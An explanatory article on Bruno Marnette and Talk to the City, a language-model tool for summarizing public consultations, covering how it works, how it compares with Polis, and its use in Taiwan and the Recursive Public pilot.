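# Bruno Marnette and Talk to the City: language-model tools for public deliberation

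## Bruno Marnette and the argument for AI-assisted deliberation

Bruno Marnette is a computer scientist who led the team behind Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research group. Talk to the City uses a large language model (an AI system that learns from text to read, sort and write language) to turn what many people write or say about a public question into a report. The report covers the topics they raised, the claims they made and the words they used.

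Deliberation is discussion in which people give and weigh reasons before they decide something together. A vote or poll collects answers without that exchange. AI-assisted deliberation uses AI to collect, sort, summarize or mediate what people say in these discussions. Supporters hope it will let governments and other bodies hear from far more people, in far more detail, than they do now. Some also want to use the same methods to let the public help decide how AI systems behave. The case for Talk to the City comes mostly from the institute's own pages, a paper by Marnette's colleagues Deger Turan and Colleen McKenzie, and a research agenda Marnette wrote with thirteen other people.

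### Marnette and the AI Objectives Institute

Marnette worked on database theory before turning to public consultation. In the University of Oxford's short biography *Bruno Marnette*, Marnette lists master's degrees in computer science from the École normale supérieure in Cachan, near Paris (2006), and in cognitive science from the EHESS, a Paris school of social sciences (2007). At the time, Marnette was close to completing an Oxford doctorate and about to start a research post at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. The doctoral thesis, dated 2010 in dblp's computer-science bibliography entry *Bruno Marnette*, deals with schema mappings, which are rules for moving data between databases with different structures. These rules can force a program to create new entries, which can trigger the rules again, and the process may never end. Marnette studied conditions that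 guarantee it will end soon enough to be useful.

In a 2018 paper, Marnette and two co-authors detected copied code by comparing pictures of it. In a 2019 paper, Marnette and three others trained a neural network to infer what kind of data each part of a JavaScript program handles. During those years Marnette headed Prodo, a British software start-up. Its entry in the British company register, Companies House's *PRODO TECH LTD*, lists Marnette as a director from 2 August 2016, with the occupation of chief executive. Companies House dissolved the company on 1 February 2022. The dblp editors updated their list of Marnette's papers in February 2026, but it stops at 2019 and omits the 2024 research agenda, so it is a poor guide to Marnette's later work.

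Peter Eckersley, for many years chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, was another co-founder of the AI Objectives Institute and its chief scientist. *Peter Eckersley's homepage* described the institute as a new non-profit for work on AI and "transformations of capitalism". Eckersley died in September 2022, and the AI entrepreneur Deger Turan took over, according to *AI Objectives Institute looks to course correct AI development* (2023), a digest of a Wired article published by the IAPP, a privacy association. The institute wanted to change the goals AI pursues rather than slow AI down. Its entry on a donation site, *AI Objectives Institute*, lists "broad public input" as one means to that end, and Talk to the City is a tool for such input.

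The institute dates the tool's design from February 2023. That October, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI risk, announced a recommended grant of $500,000 for Talk to the City and a second project called Moral Mirror (Future of Life Institute, *AI Objectives Institute*, 2023). An archived project page, the AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City*, lists Marnette as team lead. The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* from May 2024, a standard form on which developers describe a consultation method, credits seven people but not Marnette, who had signed the research agenda as a member of the institute a month earlier. It seems fair to credit Marnette with leading the early tool, but not with everything the institute has built or said since.

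### From the limits of polling to a "virtuous circle"

The institute's argument starts with trust in democracy. On the project page, its staff describe a fear that democratic institutions work too slowly for the crises they face. People who lose trust in the process participate less and are less willing to accept its results as legitimate, which makes democracy work worse and reduces trust further.

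Consulting people more often and more fully might break the spiral, but someone has to read the answers. Turan and McKenzie (2024), in *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?*, treat this as the bottleneck. Large opinion polls reach many people, but their questions are narrow and often leading. Focus groups draw out detailed opinions, but only from a few people. Referendums are slow, and most citizens don't have time to study every issue. That is why they elect representatives, who have only a limited view of what their voters want.

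If 10,000 people each write 200 words, an analyst reading 250 words a minute needs about 133 hours to read all two million words once, before sorting or comparing anything. A language model does the first pass in a small fraction of that time. In May 2024 the institute said a report on about 100 paragraph-long answers usually cost under ten dollars, or roughly ten cents an answer.

Turan and McKenzie conclude that organizers can therefore summarize a discussion while it is still going on, so that participants can respond to the summary. They also conclude that groups that could never pay for a team of analysts, especially marginalized ones, can have their members' views organized. They foresee a chatbot that asks each participant follow-up questions or explains the issue, but the institute was still developing these features in mid-2024.

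Free text also lets people raise topics that a pollster, who must choose the options in advance, might leave out. The institute recommends Talk to the City for cases where the most important topics are unknown or disputed and leaders want to avoid imposing a frame. Its example is a union asking members what to prioritize to improve working conditions. A questionnaire with boxes for pay, hours and safety would not show that members care most about, say, how managers handle complaints.

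People who answer freely can also give their reasons. In *Scaling Deliberation @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, a recorded talk, McKenzie points out that opinions change and that voting runs into dilemmas of social choice, the theory of how to combine many preferences into one decision. In the textbook case, three voters rank three policies. One ranks them A, B, C; another B, C, A; the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever policy wins, a majority prefers another. If the voters explain their rankings, however, they may find a shared aim behind them, or a fourth policy that nobody had put on the ballot. McKenzie values deliberation because it brings out the needs and values behind a preference.

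Turan and McKenzie cite precedents from older tools, but these are weaker evidence than they seem. Common Ground for Action, a video discussion system that members of the US Congress use, has reached its target of 75% consensus among participants, which they contrast with American elections. The two percentages measure different things, because a two-party election makes people take sides and a moderated discussion of policy options is designed to find overlap. They also cite Libya, where a United Nations adviser used the consultation platform Remesh in 2020 and a ceasefire followed within a week of deliberation. Many things lead to a ceasefire, so the sequence alone cannot show how much the consultation contributed. The precedents do show that officials with real responsibilities will use such tools.

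Finally, the institute reasons that if tools for collective decision-making improve as fast as AI does, people will be better able to govern AI, and better-governed AI will in turn yield better tools. It calls this a "virtuous circle". For this to work, the reports must be accurate, those in charge must read them and change their decisions as a result, and the changed decisions must reach the companies that build AI. Language models plausibly help make the reports accurate, but the other steps are matters of politics. In its early documents, the institute was modest about its progress. It described the tool on the project page as a proof of concept, and one of its stated research questions was whether language models were yet reliable enough to be helpful at all.

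### Whose values should AI follow?

Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend and value. A developer who could make a system follow any set of values would still have to choose the set, though much of the field treats alignment as a technical problem. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, published by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues in April 2024, is one attempt to address that choice. It collects proposals from researchers who worry about future superhuman systems and from researchers who study the harms of existing ones. The researchers look at an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, which is what "sociotechnical" means here. Marnette, McKenzie and Turan signed the agenda for the AI Objectives Institute, but its proposals are not individually attributed.

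Curtis and colleagues support research on formal methods for combining preferences into an objective that a programmer can put into code. They acknowledge that these methods leave three questions open: standing (who has a say), measurement (how to find out what people prefer) and aggregation (how to combine the answers). No algorithm can settle these questions neutrally. For example, a company that wants public guidance on how its chatbot should discuss abortion could consult its users, the citizens of one country, or everyone whom the answers might affect. It could hold a vote or a long conversation, and it could follow the majority or look for positions that opposed groups both accept.

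Talk to the City mainly measures opinion, and whoever runs the consultation decides whose opinions count. Turan and McKenzie used it with people who had very little power, in an activist group for former prisoners in Michigan. They also used it with the Mina Foundation to work on the governance of a decentralized autonomous organization, an online body whose members hold digital tokens. Members with more tokens have more influence, which gives the wealthy more votes.

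Curtis and colleagues argue that the people AI systems affect should have a say in how others deploy those systems, first as a matter of justice. Their second reason is that members of a group are more likely than outsiders to know how a system will affect that group, because they have lived through similar cases or heard about them from others who did. A developer who consults only people like its own staff will therefore miss harms. This second reason should matter even to readers with no interest in democratizing AI, since it makes consultation a way to find faults before release. Curtis and colleagues doubt that companies will do enough consultation voluntarily and expect that regulators will have to require it. They also call for language-model tools to reduce polarization.

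Public input can influence AI in two ways, which writing on the subject often fails to distinguish. First, it can inform decision-makers, such as legislators, regulators or a company's managers, who weigh a report against other considerations and are accountable for what they do. Turan cites the Michigan interviews, whose report reached members of Congress, as a success of this kind, though they were about prison and life after it, not AI.

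Developers can also use public input to train the model. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, told Turan that the ministry was using transcripts of two public workshops to align TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model. The method was "constitutional", meaning that developers train the model to follow a written set of principles. The public's words then shape the model without an official as intermediary, and a mistake in the summary can carry over into the model's behaviour. Tang added that people still had to do a good deal of careful reading and summarizing to produce the transcripts.

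Curtis and colleagues see an opportunity in this second route. They observe that most alignment methods already combine many people's opinions, but implicitly, through the examples and ratings used in training. The resulting mixture is hard to inspect and may be biased or offensive. They would like developers to gather stakeholders' views into an explicit specification, a written list of constraints that people can read and correct before any system acts on it. A report with claims and quotations might provide material for such a list, but someone would still have to decide how to handle conflicts between the claims. For example, "AI should respect privacy" doesn't specify what a system must do when privacy and safety conflict.

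### Objections about legitimacy and power

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) discuss the political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma", in which participation, deliberation and political equality often trade off with one another. Everyone can vote in a referendum, but few voters study the question. An assembly of citizens chosen by lot gives each member time to think and an equal chance to speak, but leaves out the rest of the country.

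Talk to the City plainly helps with participation, but its contribution to deliberation is more doubtful. A thousand people who each type an answer alone and never see one another's have not given and weighed reasons together, however good the report. On the process card, the institute acknowledges the lack of dialogue between participants as a limit of the design. Tang told Turan that the tool would be "just a glorified focus group" without a way to find cruxes, the points a disagreement depends on.

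Turan responded by treating the report as the start of a conversation. In the Michigan project, Turan found several cruxes in the interviews and put the people who disagreed in touch with each other, which by Turan's account worked very well. This is an anecdote from a project with thirteen interviewees, and such personal introductions do not scale. Still, it shows a sensible division of labour, in which software finds the disagreement and people talk it through. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) takes a similar view, considering tools such as Talk to the City and Polis, an online system in which people vote on each other's statements, a partial but meaningful solution to the trade-off between scale and depth.

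Equality is harder for software to provide. The institute assumes that whoever runs a consultation can reach a reasonably representative sample. A language model can process every answer equally thoroughly, but it cannot include the views of people who never heard about the consultation or had no time for it. Collecting more responses does not solve this if they still come from well-connected people.

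DemocracyNext, an organization that promotes citizens' assemblies, questions the idea of scale. In *Five Dimensions of Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, McKinney and Chwalisz want citizens who can resist autocracy, feel heard, empathize with others and trust one another, and the executive summary expands the definition of scale to match. If those are the aims, the number of comments a machine can process is a weak measure of success. Empathy and trust seem to grow when people meet, and uploading text doesn't bring them together. Turan would probably agree with some of this. When showing the Michigan report to the Taiwanese ministry, Turan said that people respond far more strongly to hearing a speaker's voice than to reading text, and wanted more video in the tool for that reason. But watching a stranger on video still falls short of meeting in person.

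A related fear is that organizers will let the machine do the deliberating. Early versions of Talk to the City let users chat with a language model that generated replies on behalf of a cluster of similar claims. Turan told the ministry that the AI would probably not represent the community accurately, and that this was a reason not to launch the feature with grand promises. Turan's colleagues had also objected to the phrase "in silico deliberation" in a draft post, because readers might think it meant that AI would replace human discussion. The institute's settled position, stated on the process card, is that automated analysis cannot replace human discussion and can only improve what people know when they decide. That position is defensible, but it depends on the restraint of the people who use the tool, and an official with a tight budget and a neat report may see little reason to pay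 for a meeting as well.

The "virtuous circle" also has a difficulty, because the language model that summarizes the public's views has already been aligned by the company that built it. Turan and McKenzie point out that training a model to be less offensive, by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, may skew how it reports opinions that are politically incorrect or widely considered immoral. A public consultation on what values AI should have would then be filtered through values that a company had already chosen. They suggest linking every summary to the original statements, having people write their own summaries for comparison, and asking participants to confirm that the model's summaries reflect what they meant. Asking participants adds the most legitimacy, since they can object before anyone acts on the report, but it also takes the most effort as the number of participants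 grows.

The most important objection would apply even if the summaries were perfect. Curtis and colleagues warn of "democracy washing", where an organization holds a consultation to look democratic but keeps every decision to itself. This risk is plausible because large technology companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, have been running or paying for many of the deliberative processes on AI. Curtis and colleagues want researchers to work out what a good process requires, test real processes against those requirements, and publish the results in a form practitioners can use. Above all, they want the processes to have real power over decisions about AI.

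The process card is one of the remedies that Curtis and colleagues mention, since a common form lets outsiders compare methods. It also shows that the tool is far from meeting the last demand. The institute's entries under the heading for what changes as a result of using Talk to the City are about understanding: leaders learn what their members think, participants learn how they compare with their peers, and both learn where they agree and differ. None of this changes anyone's authority, so a minister or a chief executive can commission a report and then carry on as before.

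This weakens the argument from trust more than the institute acknowledges. The institute itself says people lose faith because they doubt that the democratic process gets results. A larger, faster consultation that changes nothing gives them more reason to doubt it. Curtis and colleagues sketch a possible alternative in which several bodies would govern AI, with checks and balances between them. Some would sit permanently, like a legislature, and others only when needed, like a jury. The arrangement might include rights such as a veto over decisions about developing or deploying AI. They call for research that tests such systems in real-world pilots, with gradually increasing authority.

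## How Talk to the City works and how it differs from Polis

Talk to the City turns a spreadsheet of comments, one per row, into a report that anyone can browse. The AI Objectives Institute has built it in two ways. In the 2023 version, software groups comments by how similar they are in meaning, and a language model then names the groups. In the 2024 version, the model chooses the topics first and then sorts the comments into them. Polis, an older tool, groups people by how they vote and does not analyze the wording of comments.

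### The 2023 version: a map of arguments

*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), which Marnette wrote with six others, describes the first version step by step. A language model first extracts the key arguments from each comment. "The bus is always late and fares have gone up again" would become two arguments, one about punctuality and one about fares. The model also puts the arguments into a similar style and format, so organizers have less to clean up by hand.

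The software then converts each argument into an embedding, a list of numbers (often a thousand or more). Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. "The bus is never on time" and "Public transport makes me late for work" have no words in common, but their embeddings are close. Embeddings tend to capture what a sentence is about better than which side it takes, so "the lane will help shops" and "the lane will hurt shops" usually have close embeddings too.

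Next, a clustering engine groups nearby points. Devine and colleagues name three of its algorithms:

- UMAP squeezes the long lists of numbers down to a few while trying to keep neighbours together, which lets the software draw the arguments as dots on a flat map.
- HDBSCAN looks for regions where the dots are dense and leaves stray dots out.
- Spectral clustering links each dot to its neighbours and cuts the network where the links are weakest, into as many groups as the user asks for.

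Finally, a language model writes a label and a summary for each group.

Users came to know the map version as "scatter". A Japanese user, nishio (2024), distinguishes it from a newer "turbo" version in *from Diary 2024-07-09 TTTC commentary manuscript*, and chose scatter despite finding it very hard to install. In separate notes on the AI Objectives Institute's tool, nishio says it clusters with BERTopic, a software package that uses UMAP and HDBSCAN, so the two accounts are compatible.

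Grouping by distance doesn't always produce a coherent theme. On one map of opinions about AI governance, a cluster had a large gap down the middle, with statements about democracy on one side and about information security on the other. Devine and colleagues thought it was probably two clusters. Another cluster, about AI and power, was in the centre of the map and covered so many subjects that they found it the hardest to describe.

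### The 2024 version: topics first

Turan and McKenzie describe the newer process, which they ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The model first receives the full text of every response and drafts a two-level list of topics and subtopics. It then extracts the claims from one response at a time and files each claim under a subtopic with the passage it came from. In a third pass, it compares the claims within each subtopic and merges those that mean the same thing, keeping all the original passages. The software then sorts the topics by number of claims, draws charts and builds a web page.

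A reader can go from a topic to a subtopic, then to a claim and the quotations behind it. If the comments come from filmed interviews, the spreadsheet can include a video link and timestamp for each comment, so that the reader can watch the speaker. According to the instructions in GainForest's adapted copy of the AI Objectives Institute's code, a report takes between 30 seconds and 15 minutes to generate, depending on the size of the file.

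When the model chooses the categories, the topics are in plain words from the start, and nobody has to guess what a patch of dots has in common. If two topics overlap, the organizer can tell the model to merge them, which is much easier than adjusting the settings of a clustering algorithm.

But the first step, drafting the list of topics, now matters far more. On the map, an unusual argument still has a position, even if its cluster gets a poor label. If the model leaves a subject out of its list, it may force the claims about that subject into a topic that fits badly, or drop them. The list may also change from one run to the next. The model has to take in all the text at once to draft the list, so the amount of text it can handle limits the size of the consultation unless someone splits the material up.

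*Democracy's Compression Problem*, a Reboot Democracy blog post on AI and government listening, argues that automated synthesis is never neutral, because each act of compression determines what institutions will see. That applies to both versions. An embedding also reflects choices a company made when training the model, and these are harder to inspect than a list of topics. The 2024 design at least lets readers see and dispute the main editorial decision.

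### What the organizer can change

Users can edit the prompts that tell the model how to draft topics, extract claims and merge duplicates, each of which has its own prompt. Some less technical users found editing a prompt intimidating. The AI Objectives Institute's process card lists the settings that its staff found most useful: how many clusters to make at each level, which themes to suggest for the top level, how long the quotations should be, and how aggressively to merge similar claims.

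Turan and McKenzie recommend producing a first list of topics, then changing the prompt to merge or rename some of them. In early versions of one report, for example, most topic titles contained the word "AI", which was redundant in a consultation about AI. In their experience, revising the topics this way reliably gave clear reports.

This is sensible editing, but it gives the organizer a lot of influence. An organizer who suggests the top-level themes imposes a frame, which the tool is supposed to avoid. Turan and McKenzie argue that a language model, unlike a member of an organization who analyses other members' comments, has nothing to gain from a particular result. But the person who edits the prompts may well have something to gain, and can rerun the report until the topics look right to them. Publishing the prompts with the report would let outsiders check for this.

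Rerunning Talk to the City is cheap. The institute estimates that the language model costs roughly ten cents a response, not counting the cost of finding participants, transcribing interviews and checking the result. In the turbo version, organizers supplied their own OpenAI access key, so they paid OpenAI directly.

Readers of the turbo version could also flag a claim as inaccurate, filed under the wrong topic, or not belonging to the data, according to the AI Objectives Institute's *tttc-turbo documentation*. When the institute wrote the documentation, only the last option worked, and it removed the claim the next time the page loaded. A public report would need some check on this feature, or opponents of a claim could remove it by flagging it.

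### Chat, cruxes and the tool in 2026

Two more ambitious features were meant to make the report more like a discussion. One was the experimental chat with a cluster. In a conversation with Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Turan described chat as only the interface people know so far and expected better ones to replace it. Chat also has the weakness that its answers, unlike quotations, may be things nobody in the cluster said.

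The other feature is the search for cruxes. The AI Objectives Institute's process card includes a step that analyses disagreement between groups of respondents and suggests possible reasons for it. If some residents want a bus lane and others oppose it, the crux might be whether shoppers arrive by car or whether drivers have a right to the road. A survey could settle only the first question, so knowing which one divides the residents would help a facilitator plan the next meeting. However, free text shows only what people chose to mention. If a resident never mentioned parking, the model has to guess their view on it or leave it blank, so a suggested crux is best treated as a question to put to the participants.

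In May 2024 the AI Objectives Institute still classed the tool as alpha-stage, an early version changing rapidly. Later that year its developers moved to new code. The institute's list of software projects shows no updates to the original reports code after August 2024, while work on its successor continued into October. A September 2025 copy of the successor's description presents it as a hosted service that sorts claims into a tree of topics and subtopics, and mentions neither chat nor cruxes (AI Objectives Institute).

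There is less evidence for 2026. The newsletter directory Reletter lists a February issue of *AOI's Newsletter*, and in May the Carnegie Endowment named Talk to the City among the synthesis tools that organizations have deployed. The institute was therefore still active and outside researchers still considered the tool a working one, but neither source shows how many people use it or what has changed since 2025. The code is open source under the Affero GPL, which lets anyone build on it if they release their own version on the same terms, so others can continue the method even if the institute stops.

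### How Polis groups people

Polis came out of the Occupy movement and the Tahrir Square uprising, and its makers designed it to help large groups find agreement. Organizers start with a few "seed" statements. A participant sees one statement at a time, votes agree, disagree or pass, and can add new statements for others to vote on. Participants cannot reply to statements. Tang (2026) argues in *AI to Amplify Civic Participation* that the lack of replies removes the reward for attacking people and encourages participants to look for wording that others can live with.

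The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. If agree counts as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0, each person's row is a list of numbers. The software first reduces the table to the few dimensions along which people differ most, using methods such as principal component analysis. It then groups people by k-means clustering, which places a small number of centres among them, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

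Once Polis has grouped the participants, it can pick out the statements that most people in every group accept. This is stricter than requiring a majority of all participants. If one group has 80 members and another has 20, a statement can win 80% of the vote with no support from the smaller group.

Polis doesn't use the meaning of the statements, so it would sort people just as well if its operators couldn't read the language they were written in. This avoids the errors of a language model, but moderators have to remove duplicates by hand, and someone still has to read hundreds of statements to find out what the discussion was about. Polis usually produces only two or three groups. Devine and colleagues attribute this to its original purpose of supporting yes-or-no decisions on public policy, whereas Talk to the City was built for open questions and can produce any number of clusters.

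### An invented example: six comments on a bus lane

The table uses an invented example in which a town asks residents about a planned bus lane. Six people each write one comment, and later all six vote on every comment in Polis. Ana, Dev and Ema mostly favour the lane, and Ben, Chloe and Finn mostly oppose it.

| Comment | Author | Topic in Talk to the City | Ana, Dev and Ema: agree | Ben, Chloe and Finn: agree |
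|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses will run faster. | Ana | Travel time | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Drivers will sit in longer queues. | Ben | Travel time | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Shops will lose customers who park outside. | Chloe | Shops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Bus passengers will bring shops new customers. | Dev | Shops | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Delivery vans need a place to stop in the morning. | Ema | Shops | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
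| Without parking, shops will lose trade. | Finn | Shops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Polis puts Ana and Dev together because they vote alike, although one wrote about buses and the other about shops. Talk to the City groups Dev's comment with Chloe's because both are about shops, even though the two comments say opposite things. Comments under the same topic can therefore disagree, and a councillor who reads "Shops: four claims" would be wrong to conclude that four residents fear for the shops, since only two of the four comments express that fear.

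The number of people who raise a point is also a poor guide to how many support it. Two people raised the loss of parking, and three of the six agree with them. Only one person raised deliveries, but all six agree with that comment. It is the best basis for a compromise, and Polis finds it at once. Four of the six agree that buses will run faster, but only one of the three opponents does, so Polis would not treat that point as common ground.

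Merging makes the numbers even harder to interpret. Chloe's and Finn's comments are similar enough that the model could combine them, leaving the topic with three claims instead of four even though nobody's opinion has changed. With a more cautious setting, the topic would still have four. If 200 shopkeepers sent in the same complaint, the topic might gain 200 claims or one claim with 200 quotations.

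A claim count measures how often a subject came up, and so what people had on their minds, but it also gives talkative people more weight. In the Michigan interviews that Turan and McKenzie analysed, one participant's answers yielded 79 claims and another's 30. The process card describes reports that also show how many respondents discussed each topic, which is fairer because each person counts once. That number still can't show what the silent majority thinks, since people who agree with a point often see no need to write it down.

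### Using the two together

Talk to the City identifies what people are talking about and Polis measures who agrees, so organizers can use one to fill the gaps in the other. Devine and colleagues did this with 389 statements that participants had written and voted on in Polis. The participants were answering an open question about what the priorities for governing AI should be, and the voting groups were less distinct than usual. The researchers therefore kept the 250 statements that had more than five votes and on which at least 75% of voters gave the same answer, and used Talk to the City to map them by meaning. The map showed which subjects produced agreement and which divided people.

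Their method needs careful reading because "the same answer" could be "disagree", so a dot on the map could stand for an idea that almost everyone rejected, as happened with world government. In this case an analyst wrote the cluster descriptions, and the report warns that another analyst might reasonably have described the clusters differently.

The tools also work in the opposite order. The town in the example could collect open-ended comments first, use Talk to the City to find the main claims, and put those to a vote in Polis as seed statements. This order seems better when organizers don't yet know what the issues are, because the public would supply the statements as well as the votes. But people would have to take part twice, and some won't come back for the second round.

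A simpler method is to ask for a vote and a reason in the same form. Turan and McKenzie tried this with the Mina Foundation. The votes showed which way members leaned, and the comments were supposed to explain why. Many members voted without giving a reason, which left the report sparse.

Remesh, the platform that a United Nations adviser used in Libya, has features of both tools. Participants answer in their own words and vote on one another's answers, but a moderator sets the topics and sees much more of the results than they do. This design suits a negotiation that a mediator needs to steer. In a public consultation, it would give the organizer the control over the agenda that participants have in Polis.

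## What happened in Taiwan, the Recursive Public pilot and Japan

Taiwan was consulting its public online long before Talk to the City existed. vTaiwan, a civil-society community that dates from 2014, runs consultations that start on Polis and usually continue in a meeting of the people most affected. Devine and colleagues recall that vTaiwan made sure Uber drivers, taxi drivers, passengers and policymakers all took part in its 2015 consultation on Uber. It bases its claim to legitimacy on including the right people, and doesn't look for a representative sample. Its results have traditionally gone to Taiwan's parliament, which can act on them.

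Turan and McKenzie credit the Uber consultation to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. That must be a mistake, because the government didn't found the ministry until August 2022, according to Thian's *Turning conflicts into co-creation*. Taiwan's best-known success with digital consultation came before both the ministry and Talk to the City, which matters when judging the tool.

### Taiwan's workshops on AI

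Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs began consulting the public on AI in May 2023, when it joined a programme of alignment assemblies run by the Collective Intelligence Project, an international non-profit. An alignment assembly is a public consultation on how AI should behave or how governments should regulate it. Taiwan's cabinet was drafting an Artificial Intelligence Basic Act at the time, and the ministry's *Alignment Assemblies* page expresses hope that the results would inform policymakers and developers.

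Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held two workshops on generative AI, in Taipei and Tainan, and filmed both. In a conversation that the ministry published, Tang said it was using the workshop transcripts to align TAIDE. If it did, few consultations on AI have had so direct an effect. But it seems that Talk to the City wasn't used, since Tang told Turan in the same conversation that there had been no way to import the video into the tool. Tang's remark about TAIDE was a single sentence, and it doesn't identify any principle that the model follows because of the workshops.

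The tool had a larger role in five workshops that the Taiwan AI Academy ran in late 2023. Public hearings in Taiwan are fairly open but have little effect on policy, and the government's "listening sessions" are by invitation only, so the academy wanted something more inclusive. Marnette was involved at the planning stage. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Vehbi Deger Turan, Isabel Hou, Jia-Wei Cui*, Cui, a vTaiwan member, describes meeting Marnette, Turan and others from vTaiwan. Cui had the impression that the ministry, the academy and vTaiwan all wanted to use Talk to the City.

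More than 400 people took part in the five workshops, which covered language models in Taiwan, medical data, data sharing, education and Web3 (online services built on blockchains). The organizers first interviewed experts to choose the questions, then sent participants background reading. Some workshops used small groups. The one on Web3 used a "fishbowl", in which a few people talk in the middle and anyone in the audience can join them. The organizers transcribed everything and used GPT-4 to help sort more than 2,000 opinions. They used Talk to the City only after that, along with Polis and their own reading, to summarize the results.

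The people in these workshops deliberated face to face, and Talk to the City was used afterwards to tell everyone else what they had said. Isabel Hou, who was helping to organize the workshops, wanted a report that would let people who had missed a workshop learn what happened and join the discussion online.

The report had a category for each workshop's subject and others that cut across several workshops, including "Society and Culture" and "Individuals and Society". Turan and McKenzie take this as a sign that the tool can find themes the organizers didn't plan for. They expect a human analyst would have relied more on the five official subjects, which is plausible but a guess. Hou had planned to publish a facilitator's report beside the tool's and ask participants to comment on both, which would have been a much better test. "Society and Culture" is also broad enough to fit almost any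 discussion of technology.

Staff from the ministry and the AI Objectives Institute then interviewed several people who had used other online deliberation tools. The interviewees agreed that the report gave them more of the context and nuance of the issues than earlier tools had. One, from Taiwan's civic-technology community, found it more philosophical than Polis, which seemed closer to an ordinary poll. Their experience makes these opinions useful, though the interviewers included the tool's makers. Turan and McKenzie report no decision that followed from the workshops.

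They also mention a consultation on same-sex marriage and reports on the platforms of Taiwan's presidential candidates. The election reports drew on the candidates' past interviews, so they informed voters about politicians rather than politicians about voters. The marriage report may have been a trial on old data. Hou told the ministry that a colleague planned to test the tool on two-year-old public comments about marriage law from a government website.

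### Recursive Public

vTaiwan's method was also the model for Recursive Public, the 2023 pilot that Marnette helped to write up. Chatham House, a British think tank, ran it with vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute. The money came from OpenAI, which gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams had applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

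"Recursive" means that each consultation should feed into the next. Most consultations ask one group about one issue once, and Devine and colleagues thought this was too slow for a technology that keeps changing. They wanted one group to set the agenda, another to discuss the hardest item on it, and both to see the results and respond. In the pilot they completed only the first rounds of this process, and they recommended a longer trial.

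The team counted 528 people in an international group, 327 in an international youth group and 212 in Taiwan, or 1,067 in all. Elsewhere Devine and colleagues say more than 700 people took part in the online consultations, so some of the 1,067 may only have signed up.

The organizers recruited without paying for it, through social media, emails, professional contacts, word of mouth and newsletters, including those of Effective Altruism London and an Aspen Institute leadership programme. The youth group came from a network at Chatham House. Although the international group included people from 52 countries, 52% were from the United Kingdom, about 65% were men, and 52% worked in or around AI. Devine and colleagues defend this as a "voices in the room" approach. That defence works for a dispute like Uber's, where organizers can list the parties and check that each is present. AI affects nearly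 everyone, so no such list exists, and a group like this one mostly shows what people who already follow the subject think.

The international group discussed priorities for governing AI. The other two groups discussed the narrower question of what AI should do when human rights, such as women's rights or LGBTQ rights, conflict with local laws or culture.

| Group | Question | Statements | At least 70% agreed | At least 90% agreed |
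|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | Priorities for governing AI | 389 | 307 (79%) | 171 (44%) |
| Taiwan | Human rights and local differences | 75 | 43 (57%) | 2 (3%) |
| Youth | Human rights and local differences | 51 | 2 (4%) | 0 |

Devine and colleagues conclude that people agree on broad questions about AI but may disagree on narrower ones. This seems at least partly right. In the international group, 83 people agreed and 4 disagreed that global regulation should involve civil society, academia, industry and the open-source community, but nobody has to give anything up to agree with that. Turan made the same complaint to the ministry about a DeepMind project that had found that people agreed bike lanes are good. Turan wanted to know whether people would give up road lanes to get them.

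The narrowness of the question can't explain the gap between the Taiwanese and youth groups, however, because they discussed nearly the same one. Well over half the statements reached 70% agreement in Taiwan, and almost none did in the youth group. A likelier reason is that the Taiwanese participants share a country's laws and much of its culture, while the youth group came from all over the world. The statements also differed between the groups, because participants wrote many of them. The youth result is the more worrying one for anyone hoping to find global rules for AI by consultation.

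Three programs handled the results, including Polis, which collected the votes, and Talk to the City, which mapped the international group's statements. The map showed agreement on digital rights and the environmental cost of AI, and division over geopolitics and international governance. The tool generated nearly identical names for two clusters, "AI and Environmental Sustainability" and "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation". After reading the statements, the analysts renamed them "Conservationism" and "Techno-environmentalism", because one was about the damage AI does to the environment and the other about how AI could help protect it.

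For the youth group, the team gave the data to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which sorted 54 statements into three themes and produced a table of votes for each theme. Devine and colleagues found that this summary matched their analysts' reading well. But the figures in the table can't be the total votes on all 54 statements, though most readers would take them that way. The three rows add up to 203 disagreements, while 207 people disagreed with a single statement, that ChatGPT should answer questions on women's rights differently in different countries.

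In Taiwan, about 40 people also met in person to discuss the online results, and people wrote the summary. Most participants agreed that AI companies should not decide whether an answer is biased or discriminatory, but they argued about who should. As far as Cui knew, nobody had yet run the Taiwanese results through Talk to the City when the team reported to OpenAI. In Recursive Public, the tool therefore mapped the answers of one of the three groups.

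No decision-maker had promised to act on any of it. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that this departed significantly from vTaiwan's usual process. They suggest a follow-up that would consult several groups about one concrete decision by an AI company and give the process some limited power over that decision.

### What OpenAI did next

In January 2024 OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape its models. It also drew lessons from the ten pilots. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, which is a reason to be cautious about Recursive Public's high levels of agreement. Many found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. This supports consulting people repeatedly, but it makes any single result less reliable.

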